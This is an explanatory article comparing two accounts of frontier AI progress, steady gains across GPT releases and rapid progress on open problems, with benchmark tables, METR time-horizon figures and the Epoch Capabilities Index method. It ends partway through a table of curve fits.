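# Steady gains from GPT-2 to GPT-5, or rapid progress on open problems: how to describe the growth of frontier AI

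## The two descriptions and what each one claims

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. The best-known series is OpenAI's GPT, a family of large language models that began by predicting text and now also write software, operate computers and do mathematics. Observers describe the growth of these models in two ways. Some compare each GPT model with the one before and see moderate improvements along a steady trend. Others look at mathematics and computer science, where AI began to settle many open problems in 2026, and see fast or even accelerating growth.

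The steady-gains description is common enough to appear in a textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety organization, which uses the GPT series as the standard example of continuous progress. According to the textbook, GPT-3 improved significantly on GPT-2, and GPT-4 on GPT-3, but neither completely surprised anyone who knew how much the scale had grown and the training methods had improved. The open-problems description is newer, because until recently there were almost no examples to support it.

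### The GPT series and how its training changed

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. According to *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company trained the model simply to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. This is now called pretraining, because other stages of training follow it. GPT-3 came out in 2020 and GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. Both relied mainly on the same method at a larger scale, though OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4's size.

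The training method changed in September 2024, when OpenAI released an early version of o1, the first of its reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reinforcement learning taught the model to use this working productively. In outline, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the kinds of working that led to correct answers more likely. The method doesn't need solutions written by people, but it does need answers that a program can check, which is why it suits mathematics and coding so well.

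GPT-5 followed on August 7, 2025. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) presented it as a single system that answers some requests quickly and reasons longer about others, and called it a significant leap, though many users were disappointed. Releases then came much faster. 9to5Mac lists GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and GPT-5.2 in December, and versions 5.3 to 5.6 appeared during the first eight months of 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first GPT-6 model, on September 3, 2026, initially to a limited set of organizations, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI still named pretraining as a source of progress, crediting Astra to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" in a statement that 9to5Google quoted.

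Comparing GPT-2 with GPT-4 mostly means comparing pretraining runs, while comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5 or GPT-6 Astra mixes the effects of two training methods. A trend that fits the early models therefore won't necessarily fit the later ones.

### Benchmark questions and open problems

Most evidence for steady gains comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known correct answers or automatic checks, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran into this problem when it compared the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. OpenAI's o3 had already reached 93% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, and o4-mini had reached 99% on HumanEval,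 a set of short programming tasks. Most benchmarks easy enough to give GPT-3 a meaningful score had saturated before GPT-5 existed, and the ones that separated GPT-4 from GPT-5 would have been too hard to measure GPT-3 usefully. Epoch AI therefore had to use different benchmarks for the two steps. It also pointed out that percentage points don't measure progress evenly, since going from 90% to 95% is arguably harder than going from 50% to 55%.

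An open problem is a question that no one had answered when the model tried it. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was an open problem until a proof produced with AI appeared in November 2026. Depending on the problem, a solution may be a proof, a single counterexample, or a construction that beats the best one known.

Since there is no answer key, someone or something has to check the argument itself. Specialists can read it, which may take months, or the solver can supply a formal proof that a program such as Lean can check step by step. A formal proof removes nearly all doubt about the reasoning. People then only have to confirm that the formal statement matches the question they meant to ask.

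Benchmark questions and open problems differ in more than difficulty. Whoever writes a benchmark question knows that an answer exists and roughly how long it takes to find. Nobody knows that about an open problem, which may be false as stated or out of reach of every existing method. A benchmark also gives a success rate, because every model faces the same questions and failures count. Announcements of solved problems seldom list the problems that the model tried and failed to solve. Once an open problem is solved, it leaves the pool, so the next model faces a different and probably harder set.

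### What "incremental" can mean

People who call AI progress incremental may mean that each release is a small step beyond the last, that the rate of progress has stayed constant, or that no single jump stands out from the trend. One of these claims can easily be true while another is false.

The size of a step depends on how often a company releases models. Almost 29 months separate GPT-4 from GPT-5, while the seven numbered steps from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra took about 13 months in total. Even if ability had grown at the same pace throughout, each of those seven steps would have looked far smaller than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

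Whether growth is constant depends on the units. A quantity that gains ten points every year grows at a constant rate, as does one that doubles every year when measured on a logarithmic scale, though few people would call yearly doubling incremental. Whether the rate has stayed constant is an empirical question. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four metrics around the arrival of reasoning models. The exception was WeirdML V2, a coding test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools. Only about a year of its data came from before reasoning models, which was too little to rule out a change.

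For single jumps the most careful definition comes from AI Impacts, a research project that collected historical cases of sudden technological progress. It measures a discontinuity by how many years the earlier trend would have needed to produce the same gain, less the years that actually passed:

discontinuity in years = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier yearly rate − years since the last value

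AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a technology that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year, until a new development took it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and because only five years have passed, the discontinuity is 95 years. If nothing improves for a century and then all the expected progress arrives at once, the discontinuity is zero, because the technology has only caught up with its earlier trend. AI Impacts calls ten years or more a moderate discontinuity and a hundred or more a large one.

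The same series of scores can pass some of these tests and fail another. Suppose, for example, that a company's models score as follows on a scale with no maximum.

| Release | Score | Gain on the previous release | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, year 1 | 100 | – | – |
| January, year 2 | 110 | 10 | 10 points a year |
| January, year 3 | 120 | 10 | 10 points a year |
| January, year 4 | 130 | 10 | 10 points a year |
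| Every second month, March of year 4 to January of year 5 | 135, 140, 145, 150, 155, 160 | 5 each | 30 points a year |

The steps between releases have halved, so a user who tries each new model would say that progress is getting more incremental, but the yearly rate has tripled. There is also no real discontinuity. The March release came two months after the previous one and gained as much as half a year used to bring, which puts it four months ahead of schedule. To be ten years ahead, it would have had to gain about 102 points at once. If the company had skipped the five releases between the two Januaries, the same technical progress would have appeared as one step of 30 points, three times the size of the earlier steps.

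Land speed records are one historical case of this sort. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015) compared them with a single straight line and found no discontinuity of more than ten years. But soon after the first jet-propelled car, the pace of improvement rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year, which is a trend break, a lasting change in the rate. When the investigation split the same records into several straight lines, it found four discontinuities of 12 to 25 years, so the result can depend on how one draws the earlier trend.

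The thresholds also suit old technologies better than AI. GPT-2 is less than eight years old, so a ten-year discontinuity, measured at the series' average pace, would require one release to add more than the whole series has added since GPT-2. A jump worth two or three years would matter a great deal to anyone making plans, but it would not count as a discontinuity. Continuous progress can also be fast. The LessWrong essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who defines continuous progress as very powerful AI arriving before incredibly powerful AI. Christiano expects years between the two, but his definition does not require them.

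### What "rapid progress on open problems" can mean

Not long ago, the usual complaint was that AI had made no progress on open problems at all. In April 2025, four months before GPT-5, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *Questions about the Future of AI* that although models had memorized practically every known fact, "these models haven't, as far as I know, made a single new discovery." A person who knew that much, Patel argued, would keep noticing connections between fields. Patel had been asking people about this for more than a year, and in February 2025 Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* relayed the report that no one had given a good answer.

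To explain the missing discoveries, the writer Scott Alexander suggested that a mind connects two ideas only when it attends to both at once, and that there are too many possible pairs to search quickly. Another correspondent doubted that widely read people had left easy connections unfound. Patel replied that people do find such connections with far less knowledge, and that the number of pairs grows with the square of what is known, so humans could hardly have found them all. Patel also saw that the missing discoveries supported two opposite forecasts. The models might lack something essential, or they might pull far ahead of people once they acquired it, because they already had the knowledge.

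By August 2026 there were enough discoveries to count. In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, looked for changes of slope in public records. Their work helps separate three claims that "rapid progress" can cover: that more problems are solved each year, that the problems solved are harder, and that people contribute less to each solution.

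Counting solved problems requires a list drawn up beforehand. The mathematician Ben Green has circulated about 100 open problems since 2018, and 13 of them have dated solutions from 2019 to 2025, a little under two a year. In roughly the eight months after Green's revision of December 2025, three more were fully or partly solved, two of them with AI. At the old rate, one would expect 1.2 in that time, and if solutions arrive independently, three or more would occur by chance about one time in eight. Cunningham and Rush call the evidence from such lists weak, and that seems right for the lists they had in August.

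Difficulty has no agreed unit. Monthly submissions in combinatorics to the main preprint server roughly doubled between January and July 2026, from 377 to 743, but the number of papers is a poor measure of their depth. People usually judge a problem's difficulty by how long it has been open, how many specialists have tried it, and whether it appears on a famous list. The Jacobian conjecture, for instance, was on the list of 18 problems that Stephen Smale drew up in 1998 for the next century, and in 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude Fable found a counterexample in three and more dimensions. Age alone is a poor guide, because some problems stay open for decades through neglect.

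The amount of human help is the hardest thing for outsiders to see. Anthropic reported that its result on the Riemann hypothesis came after a staff member who is not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem and left the mathematical choices to the model. Cunningham and Rush collected several such accounts and warned that a generic prompt can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and verifying the solution.

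If AI settled a thousand neglected questions in a year, each chosen and checked by a specialist, progress would be rapid only when measured by the number of problems solved. Proving one famous conjecture from a one-line request would barely change that number but would be far more startling.

### What would count against each description

The steady-gains description is worth testing only if it means more than that GPT-5.1 resembled GPT-5. A usable version is that later frontier models will fall close to a trend fitted to earlier ones. A run of models well above the trend for a year or more would count against this, as would a single jump equal to several years of gains at the trend rate. So would a long run below the trend, since a slowdown also breaks it.

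According to the open-problems description, AI has pushed the number of solutions per year on lists of problems fixed in advance well above the earlier rate, the solved problems include some that specialists had seriously tried, and people supply less of the work than before. The description would be weakened if the rate on such lists stayed the same, if the solutions turned out to be in the older literature, or if experts had supplied the decisive ideas. There is already evidence against its broadest form, that AI is speeding up discovery everywhere. Cunningham and Rush found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software vulnerabilities and a likely one in mathematics, but no clear acceleration in seven records of algorithmic efficiency. For example, the chess program Stockfish has gained around 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of a change in that rate.

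Both descriptions can be true of the same model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the new model scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 60.9. On that index alone, the release would look like a standstill. The announcement also says that Astra helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. The index averages over many tasks, but solving an open problem takes only one success, so slow growth in the average may be enough to bring a particular problem within reach.

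The two descriptions conflict only when one side holds that the models' underlying ability has grown at a constant rate and the other holds that this growth has sped up. A list of solved problems alone cannot show which side is right, because growth at a constant rate could have produced the same list.

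## Scores of successive GPT models compared

Epoch AI compared GPT-4 and GPT-5 with their predecessors and found very large gains in percentage points for both. For each comparison, it chose benchmarks that people in AI cited widely at the time and that the older model did badly on. Many people had felt that GPT-5 was a smaller step than GPT-4.

The table below gives some gains of this kind. The scores on MMLU, HumanEval and SWE-bench Verified come from *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, an article in the AI newsletter Obsolete. The others come from a collection maintained by Epoch AI.

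| Benchmark | What it tests | Older model | Newer model | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | GPT-3: 44% | GPT-4: 86% | 42 |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | GPT-3: 0% | GPT-4: 67% | 67 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | GPT-4 (June 2023): 31% | GPT-5: 85% | 54 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real-world coding | GPT-4 Turbo (late 2023): 2.8% | GPT-5: 65% | 62 |
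| SimpleBench | Common sense | GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024): 25% | GPT-5: 57% | 32 |
| FrontierMath | Research-level mathematics | GPT-4o (2024): 0% | GPT-5: 25% | 25 |

GPT-5 gained much less than GPT-4 had on the older benchmarks, with 26 points on HumanEval and only a few on MMLU. A New Scientist journalist who reported that GPT-5's gains were smaller named these two benchmarks when Obsolete asked for examples. But after GPT-4, only 14 points remained to be gained on MMLU and 33 on HumanEval, so no successor could have matched GPT-4's gains of 42 and 67 points, respectively.

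Newer benchmarks, by contrast, can be too hard to distinguish older models. Questions in GPQA Diamond offer four answers, so guessing earns about 25%. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 28% and GPT-4 31%, so GPT-4 looks hardly better than its predecessor. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gives GPT-2 and o1 as an example of two models too far apart to compare meaningfully on such tests.

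Epoch AI also could not get scores for the first version of GPT-4 on three of the chosen benchmarks. For GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, it used an update from June 2023. For a mock version of AIME, an American school mathematics contest, the earliest available version was GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024. Later versions were usually better, so using them tends to make the gain to GPT-5 look smaller than it was. On GPQA Diamond, for instance, the April 2024 version scored 47%, and using it instead of the June 2023 update would reduce the gain to GPT-5 from 54 points to 38.

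Epoch AI itself calls the method naive and the comparison subjective. Choosing benchmarks that the older model did badly on guarantees room for a large gain, and researchers keep designing new benchmarks around tasks that current models can't quite do. The comparison is good evidence that GPT-5 was far better than GPT-4, but only weak evidence that the two steps were about equal.

### Growth in task length

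METR's time horizon is a better common scale because it has no built-in maximum. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times as long as GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times as long as GPT-4's.

The second step looks smaller, but it also took less time. A 36-fold increase is about 5.2 doublings, which took about 33 months, and a 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, which took 29. The time horizon therefore doubled about every six months, or slightly more slowly, in both periods. The same calculation works for any two models:

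doubling time = time between releases ÷ log₂(growth factor)

The next table applies it to four steps. The GPT-2 and GPT-3 figures are METR's early estimates, as McCreary reproduces them in *AI Doubling Rate*. The last row uses the o3 and GPT-5 figures that LessWrong commenter tdko compared in *tdko's Shortform* when GPT-5 came out.

| Step | Time horizon | Growth | Days between releases | Doubling time |
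|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 2.4 s to 8.9 s | 3.7-fold | 469 | 248 days |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 8.9 s to 5.4 min | 36-fold | 1,020 | 197 days |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 5.4 min to 2 h 17 min | 25-fold | 877 | 189 days |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 1 h 32 min to 2 h 17 min | 1.5-fold | 113 | 197 days |

METR's later *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the task set from 170 tasks to 228, which changed the relative size of the steps. The estimate for GPT-4 fell to 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's rose to 214 minutes, a 61-fold step with a doubling time of 148 days. METR did not re-estimate GPT-3, which would have required significant changes to the software that lets a model use tools. Combining GPT-3's old estimate with GPT-4's new one gives a 24-fold step with a doubling time of 224 days. On these numbers, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was both larger and faster than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

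METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports a further correction that lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. This may be why Epoch AI's *GPT-5* page, which compares the model with later ones, lists its horizon as 203 minutes. That is still nearly 60 times METR's January figure for GPT-4. Which of the two steps looks larger depends on the choice of tasks, but GPT-5 does not fall behind the earlier pace on either set.

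### Why the step to GPT-5 looked small

Few users went straight from the original GPT-4 to GPT-5 in August 2025. According to *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI had released GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1, o3, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1 in between. Compared with o3, released in April 2025, GPT-5 brought little that a user would notice. In the Epoch AI collection, scores rose from 82% to 85% on GPQA Diamond and from 53% to 57% on SimpleBench, but more sharply on FrontierMath, from 10% to 25%.

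The time horizon grew only about 1.5-fold from o3 to GPT-5 because the two models came out just 113 days apart. Its doubling time was 197 days, the same as between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

This close match is partly luck. METR originally gave error ranges of 48 to 165 minutes for o3 and 68 to 281 minutes for GPT-5, so the true step could have been much smaller or much larger than 1.5-fold. GPT-4's range, 2.5 to 10.3 minutes, is far below GPT-5's, so the step between those two is much safer to interpret. Gains between later releases were just as erratic. METR put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025, at 2 hours 42 minutes and described the gain on GPT-5 as on trend. A few months later, as tdko noted, Claude Opus 4.6 reached nearly three times the horizon of Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.3 then scored below GPT-5.2.

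The growth between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was also uneven. METR had measured GPT-4o, first released in May 2024, at 9.2 minutes with the original tasks. The 25-fold increase therefore breaks down into three parts:

- 1.7-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, over 14 months
- tenfold from GPT-4o to o3, over 11 months
- 1.5-fold from o3 to GPT-5, in under four months

Most of the growth came with the reasoning models that preceded GPT-5. Comparing only the numbered models hides this because it averages a slow year with a very fast one, so the steady doubling time in the table is weaker evidence for steady growth than it seems.

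OpenAI could also have given the name GPT-5 to an earlier model. In *GPT-5*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford thought that o1 deserved the name because it came closest to the kind of shift that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had brought. Obsolete made a similar case for o3. If OpenAI had called o3 GPT-5, the increase from GPT-4 would have been 17-fold in 25 months, with nearly the same doubling time, and the model released in August 2025 would have seemed like a routine update.

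Releases from competing companies split the gain into still smaller steps. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into one scale, and Epoch AI calculated how long each model held the top score. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. By June 2026, 17 later models had taken the lead in turn, for a median of about seven weeks each. Among these, o1 led the longest, at 98 days, and GPT-5 led for 61.

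The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* gives two possible explanations for these figures. GPT-4 may have been an outlier that other companies needed a year to match, or competition may have become much fiercer, so that the top score now rises in smaller, more frequent steps. According to Epoch AI, the top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. This is consistent with both explanations but rules out a slowdown.

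At 14 points a year, scores rise about two points in seven weeks. The error range for GPT-5's score spans nine points, and Epoch AI counts a new leader however small the margin. Many changes of leader are therefore too small to confirm with the index, let alone for a user to notice. Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* says progress had seemed slow for some time partly because the steps were so small and frequent. The blogger Zvi similarly argued in *GPT-5* that critics had ignored the gains from GPT-4o and the reasoning models, which had already delivered the most impressive improvements before GPT-5.

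### How commentators read GPT-5

The name GPT-5 had raised expectations. According to Understanding AI's *Is GPT-5 a phenomenal success*, OpenAI had no model in early 2025 that could meet them, so it used the name to relaunch ChatGPT as a product. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced in February that GPT-5 would be a system combining much of OpenAI's technology, including o3.

In the New Yorker article *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* (2025), the computer scientist Cal Newport saw diminishing returns from pretraining as a deeper cause of the disappointment. In his account, GPT-3 and GPT-4 owed their leaps to pretraining larger models on more text. After GPT-4 this produced smaller gains, and from autumn 2024 the companies turned to post-training, which refines a pretrained model for particular kinds of task. Newport compared pretraining to building a car and post-training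 to tuning it. He thought post-training could raise scores on specific benchmarks but did not expect it to produce the large practical leaps of the past, so AI might stay about as good as it was for a while. A line above the article described GPT-5 as the latest sign that progress on large language models "has stalled."

GPT-5 was a poor test of the claim about pretraining. *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that computing power for pretraining grew roughly a hundredfold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, with no major increase from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. It concludes that GPT-5 was not a big step up from GPT-4, but that this did not mean progress had stalled. Epoch AI roughly estimates that GPT-5 took about an eighth of the computation used for xAI's Grok 4, yet GPT-5 scored slightly higher on the ECI. This partly supports Newport, since a much larger training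 run had not produced a better model, but it also means that OpenAI had found improvements that did not depend on larger training runs.

Models released after GPT-5 did not show the predicted stall. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 ranked first of 136 models at its release and 71st of 242 by November 2026. The best score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, was 96%, compared with 10% for GPT-5. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest part, the best score was 100%, compared with 22% for GPT-5. The longest time horizon was 17 hours 25 minutes, though METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its tasks give unreliable figures above 16 hours.

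Scores on other benchmarks rose less. Epoch AI gives GPT-5 74% on SWE-bench Verified, and the best later model had reached only 83%. The University of Edinburgh's *GPT-5 has AI just plateaued* cited the model's 42% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of hard questions from many fields, as a sign of its limits. Epoch AI gives GPT-5 only 25% on that exam and the best later model 55%, so the score more than doubled but remained far from the maximum.

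Newport's narrower point, that the gains are concentrated in particular kinds of task, has held up better. Wildeford, who did not think that progress had stalled, made the related argument that benchmarks favour the easily checked tasks on which reinforcement learning helps most, so the scores probably overstate progress on messier work. METR found that AI agents do substantially worse when graders judge all of their work instead of running automatic tests. A rise from 10% to 96% on a set of puzzles is therefore weak evidence of how much more useful the models have become for office work.

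Some sceptics had made a milder case in spring 2025, before GPT-5 was released. They saw a moderate improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and another from GPT-4 to o3-mini, an early reasoning model. They considered most benchmarks too narrow to measure general intelligence. They preferred ARC-AGI-2 because people find its puzzles easy, while GPT models up to GPT-4.5 scored about zero on it.

"Moderate" progress has no agreed definition, but the term doesn't fit the available measures well. The time horizon rose about ninefold from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in a single year, and in the Epoch AI collection the score on GPQA Diamond rose from 31% for GPT-4 to 77% for o3-mini. Scores on the puzzles that sceptics preferred as a benchmark have since risen in the same way. Sceptics could reasonably reply that the puzzles also turned out to measure a narrow skill, and that profits and jobs would be a better test,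 but then they can't use the scores of GPT models as evidence that progress was moderate.

Wildeford called GPT-5 a small step for intelligence and exactly what past trends implied. On several benchmarks it only matched its rivals or fell slightly behind them. Wildeford's model had predicted a time horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes, with a range of 1.4 to 4.4 hours, and METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes. Wildeford therefore saw no reason to change a median forecast of 2033 for artificial general intelligence.

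This reading has held up best as a description of August 2025. It separated the size of the step from the pace of progress, which much of the press coverage did not. Wildeford also made the stronger claim that GPT-5 ruled out very rapid progress from scaling up reinforcement learning, because such progress would have produced a leap. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reached a similar view in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

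That was fair for the months before GPT-5, but one release could not show what larger training runs would achieve. Wildeford had noted that the computing power for a model ten times the size of GPT-4.5 would probably not exist until the end of 2025. From GPT-5's release to November 2026, the top ECI score rose from 150 to 173, or about 18 points a year. That is somewhat faster than the earlier rate of 14 points a year, but far slower than the sudden takeoff Wildeford had ruled out.

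Obsolete blamed GPT-5's reception on an unfair comparison. Reviewers compared GPT-5 with rival models only a few months old, but they remembered GPT-4 in comparison with much older technology. ChatGPT had launched with GPT-3.5, so early users who moved to GPT-4 saw a ninefold increase in time horizon. GPT-5's time horizon was 25 times GPT-4's, but few people still had GPT-4 in mind. On one composite of leading benchmarks, GPT-4 scored 25 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 69. GPT-5 could also take in 400,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at once, up from 33,000 for GPT-4, and the price of a million tokens had fallen from $37.50 to $3.44.

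Obsolete worried that the claim that AI progress had stalled was already influencing policy. Two days after GPT-5's release, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong." The newsletter allowed that GPT-5 might be a relative slowdown, though later figures make this doubtful. It also conceded that some early advances mattered in ways that benchmark scores miss. The original GPT-3 could barely follow instructions, and once a model can, later models have fewer such basic abilities left to gain.

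In the same article, Obsolete predicted that no company would repeat the shock of GPT-4 until AI could automate AI research, because rivals now follow each other too closely. On the ECI, at least, GPT-4 led for a year, and no later model had come close to that by June 2026.

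## Indices that combine many benchmarks

Epoch AI launched the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in October 2025 because no single benchmark suits both old and new models. The index estimates one ability score for each model from several dozen benchmarks, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Epoch AI wrote with researchers at Google DeepMind. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, Google DeepMind also paid for the paper, but Epoch AI has full rights over the index, which ranks Google's models against those of its competitors.

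### How the index is built

Schools face a similar problem when students sit different exams. The usual solution, item response theory, estimates the difficulty of the exams and the ability of the students at the same time. Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies it to AI with a formula for the score that a particular model should get on a particular benchmark:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

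C is the model's ability, which is its ECI score. D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's steepness. σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1, and each new model's capability is ten points higher than the previous model's.

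| Ability (C) | Expected score | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 27% | – |
| 140 | 50% | 23 |
| 150 | 73% | 23 |
| 160 | 88% | 15 |
| 170 | 95% | 7 |

Ability rises evenly, but the gains in score shrink from 23 points to 7. Judged by this benchmark alone, progress would seem to have slowed to less than a third of its earlier pace. The formula therefore predicts gains as small as GPT-5's on MMLU even for a much more capable model.

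Benchmarks also differ in steepness, or how quickly scores rise with a model's ability. The coding test WeirdML and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but WeirdML has a steepness of 0.08 and ARC-AGI 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more points of ability on WeirdML but about 13 on ARC-AGI. If ability rose by 14 points a year, that rise would take two and a half years on WeirdML and eleven months on ARC-AGI.

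The formula can compare two models that have no benchmark in common by using a third model that shares one with each. Suppose that an old model scores 27% and a middle one 73% on an easy benchmark, while the middle model scores 27% and a new one 50% on a hard benchmark. If both benchmarks have a steepness of 0.1, the middle model's ability is 20 points higher than the old model's, and the new model's is 10 points higher than the middle model's. The new model's ability is therefore 30 points higher than the old model's.

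The real calculation does this for all models and benchmarks at once, and must also estimate each benchmark's steepness. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near either end are poor measures of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that estimated ability rose in a straight line over time. The method did not build in this trend, because it does not use release dates, training computation or company names.

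Only differences between scores on Epoch AI's index have meaning. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and these two scores set the scale for all the others. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* page, a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, though critics object that the index has no true units. When the index came out, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, the 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5 correspond to 4.8 doublings, close to what METR originally measured.

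### Scores from GPT-4 to November 2026

The first four scores below come from Epoch AI's list of September 1, 2026. The last two are newer figures that Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart gave in *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

| Model | Release | ECI | Gain on the model above | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 14, 2023 | 126.2 | – | – |
| o1 | December 17, 2024 | 142.7 | 16.5 | 9.3 |
| o3 | April 16, 2025 | 147.1 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
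| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 150 | 2.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | 169 | 19 | about 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9, 2026 | 174 | 5 | about 27 |

According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matches Claude Fable 5.2 on the index. Both models came out in the same month.

GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4 and came out 29 months later. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 24 points higher than GPT-5 and came out 15 months later, so by this measure AI improved by the same amount in about half the time.

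Yearly rates calculated over short intervals are unreliable. Only 67 days separate GPT-6 Astra from Claude Fable 5.2, so an error of one point in either score would change the rate by more than five points a year. Lee reported a score of 166 for Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, but by November the score was 169. With the earlier score, the rate from GPT-5 to Astra would be 15 points a year instead of 18.

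In November Epoch AI also began using a Bayesian model to calculate ECI scores, as described in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026). The new method gives better-justified error ranges and allows direct comparisons between models. For example, it gives Astra a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. Scores can also shift slightly when new results are added, which is probably why the best score of November 2026 is sometimes given as 173 and sometimes as 174.

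Averaging over long intervals, on the other hand, hides changes of pace. GPT-4o came 14 months after GPT-4 and scored only 2.6 points higher. Seven months later, o1 scored nearly 14 points above GPT-4o. The average over the full 21 months was 9.3 points a year.

GPT-4's score is also the least certain in the table, with a 90% range of 121 to 130. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, gives GPT-4 a score of 122, which may reflect the new method or a later version of the model. If 122 is right, scores rose about 12 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5 instead of 10.

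Epoch AI's index does not reach back to GPT-2. Epoch AI normally leaves out models from before 2023 because they have too few scores on the benchmarks in the index. It relaxed this rule for one analysis, but found only two models from 2019 and 2020 to add, so it started the series in December 2021. It also advises caution with scores from before 2023. The index therefore can't show whether the steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 followed the same trend as later ones.

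### The trend break of 2024

The analysis with the older models covered the four years to December 2025. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines that meet at one date to the 17 models that had set a new record. It tried 5,000 possible dates, and April 8, 2024 gave the best fit. The best score rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and by 15.5 points per year after it.

To see how much this result depended on particular models, Epoch AI drew 2,000 random samples from the records. Two lines described the data better than one in 80% to 90% of the samples, depending on how heavily the comparison penalized the extra line. The date and size of the speed-up were less certain. The 90% range was March 2023 to August 2024 for the date and 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the size.

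All of those dates come before September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, but reasoning models could still be the cause. If they brought a sudden jump, a fit made of two connected lines could only approximate it by bending before the jump happened.

In April 2026 Epoch AI published a broader study that allowed for a jump. It used four measures:

- the ECI, with GPT-3.5 added so that the series began in March 2022
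- METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, where regular doubling makes a straight line
- a mathematics index that Epoch AI built from single questions in several benchmarks, from school competitions to research-level problems
- a similar index built from results on WeirdML V2

It then fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas below, y is the measure, t is time in years, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data.

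| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | A constant rate |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump, then a new constant rate |
| Piecewise line | A line with at most one bend | At most one change of rate |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | A rate that rises more and more slowly |
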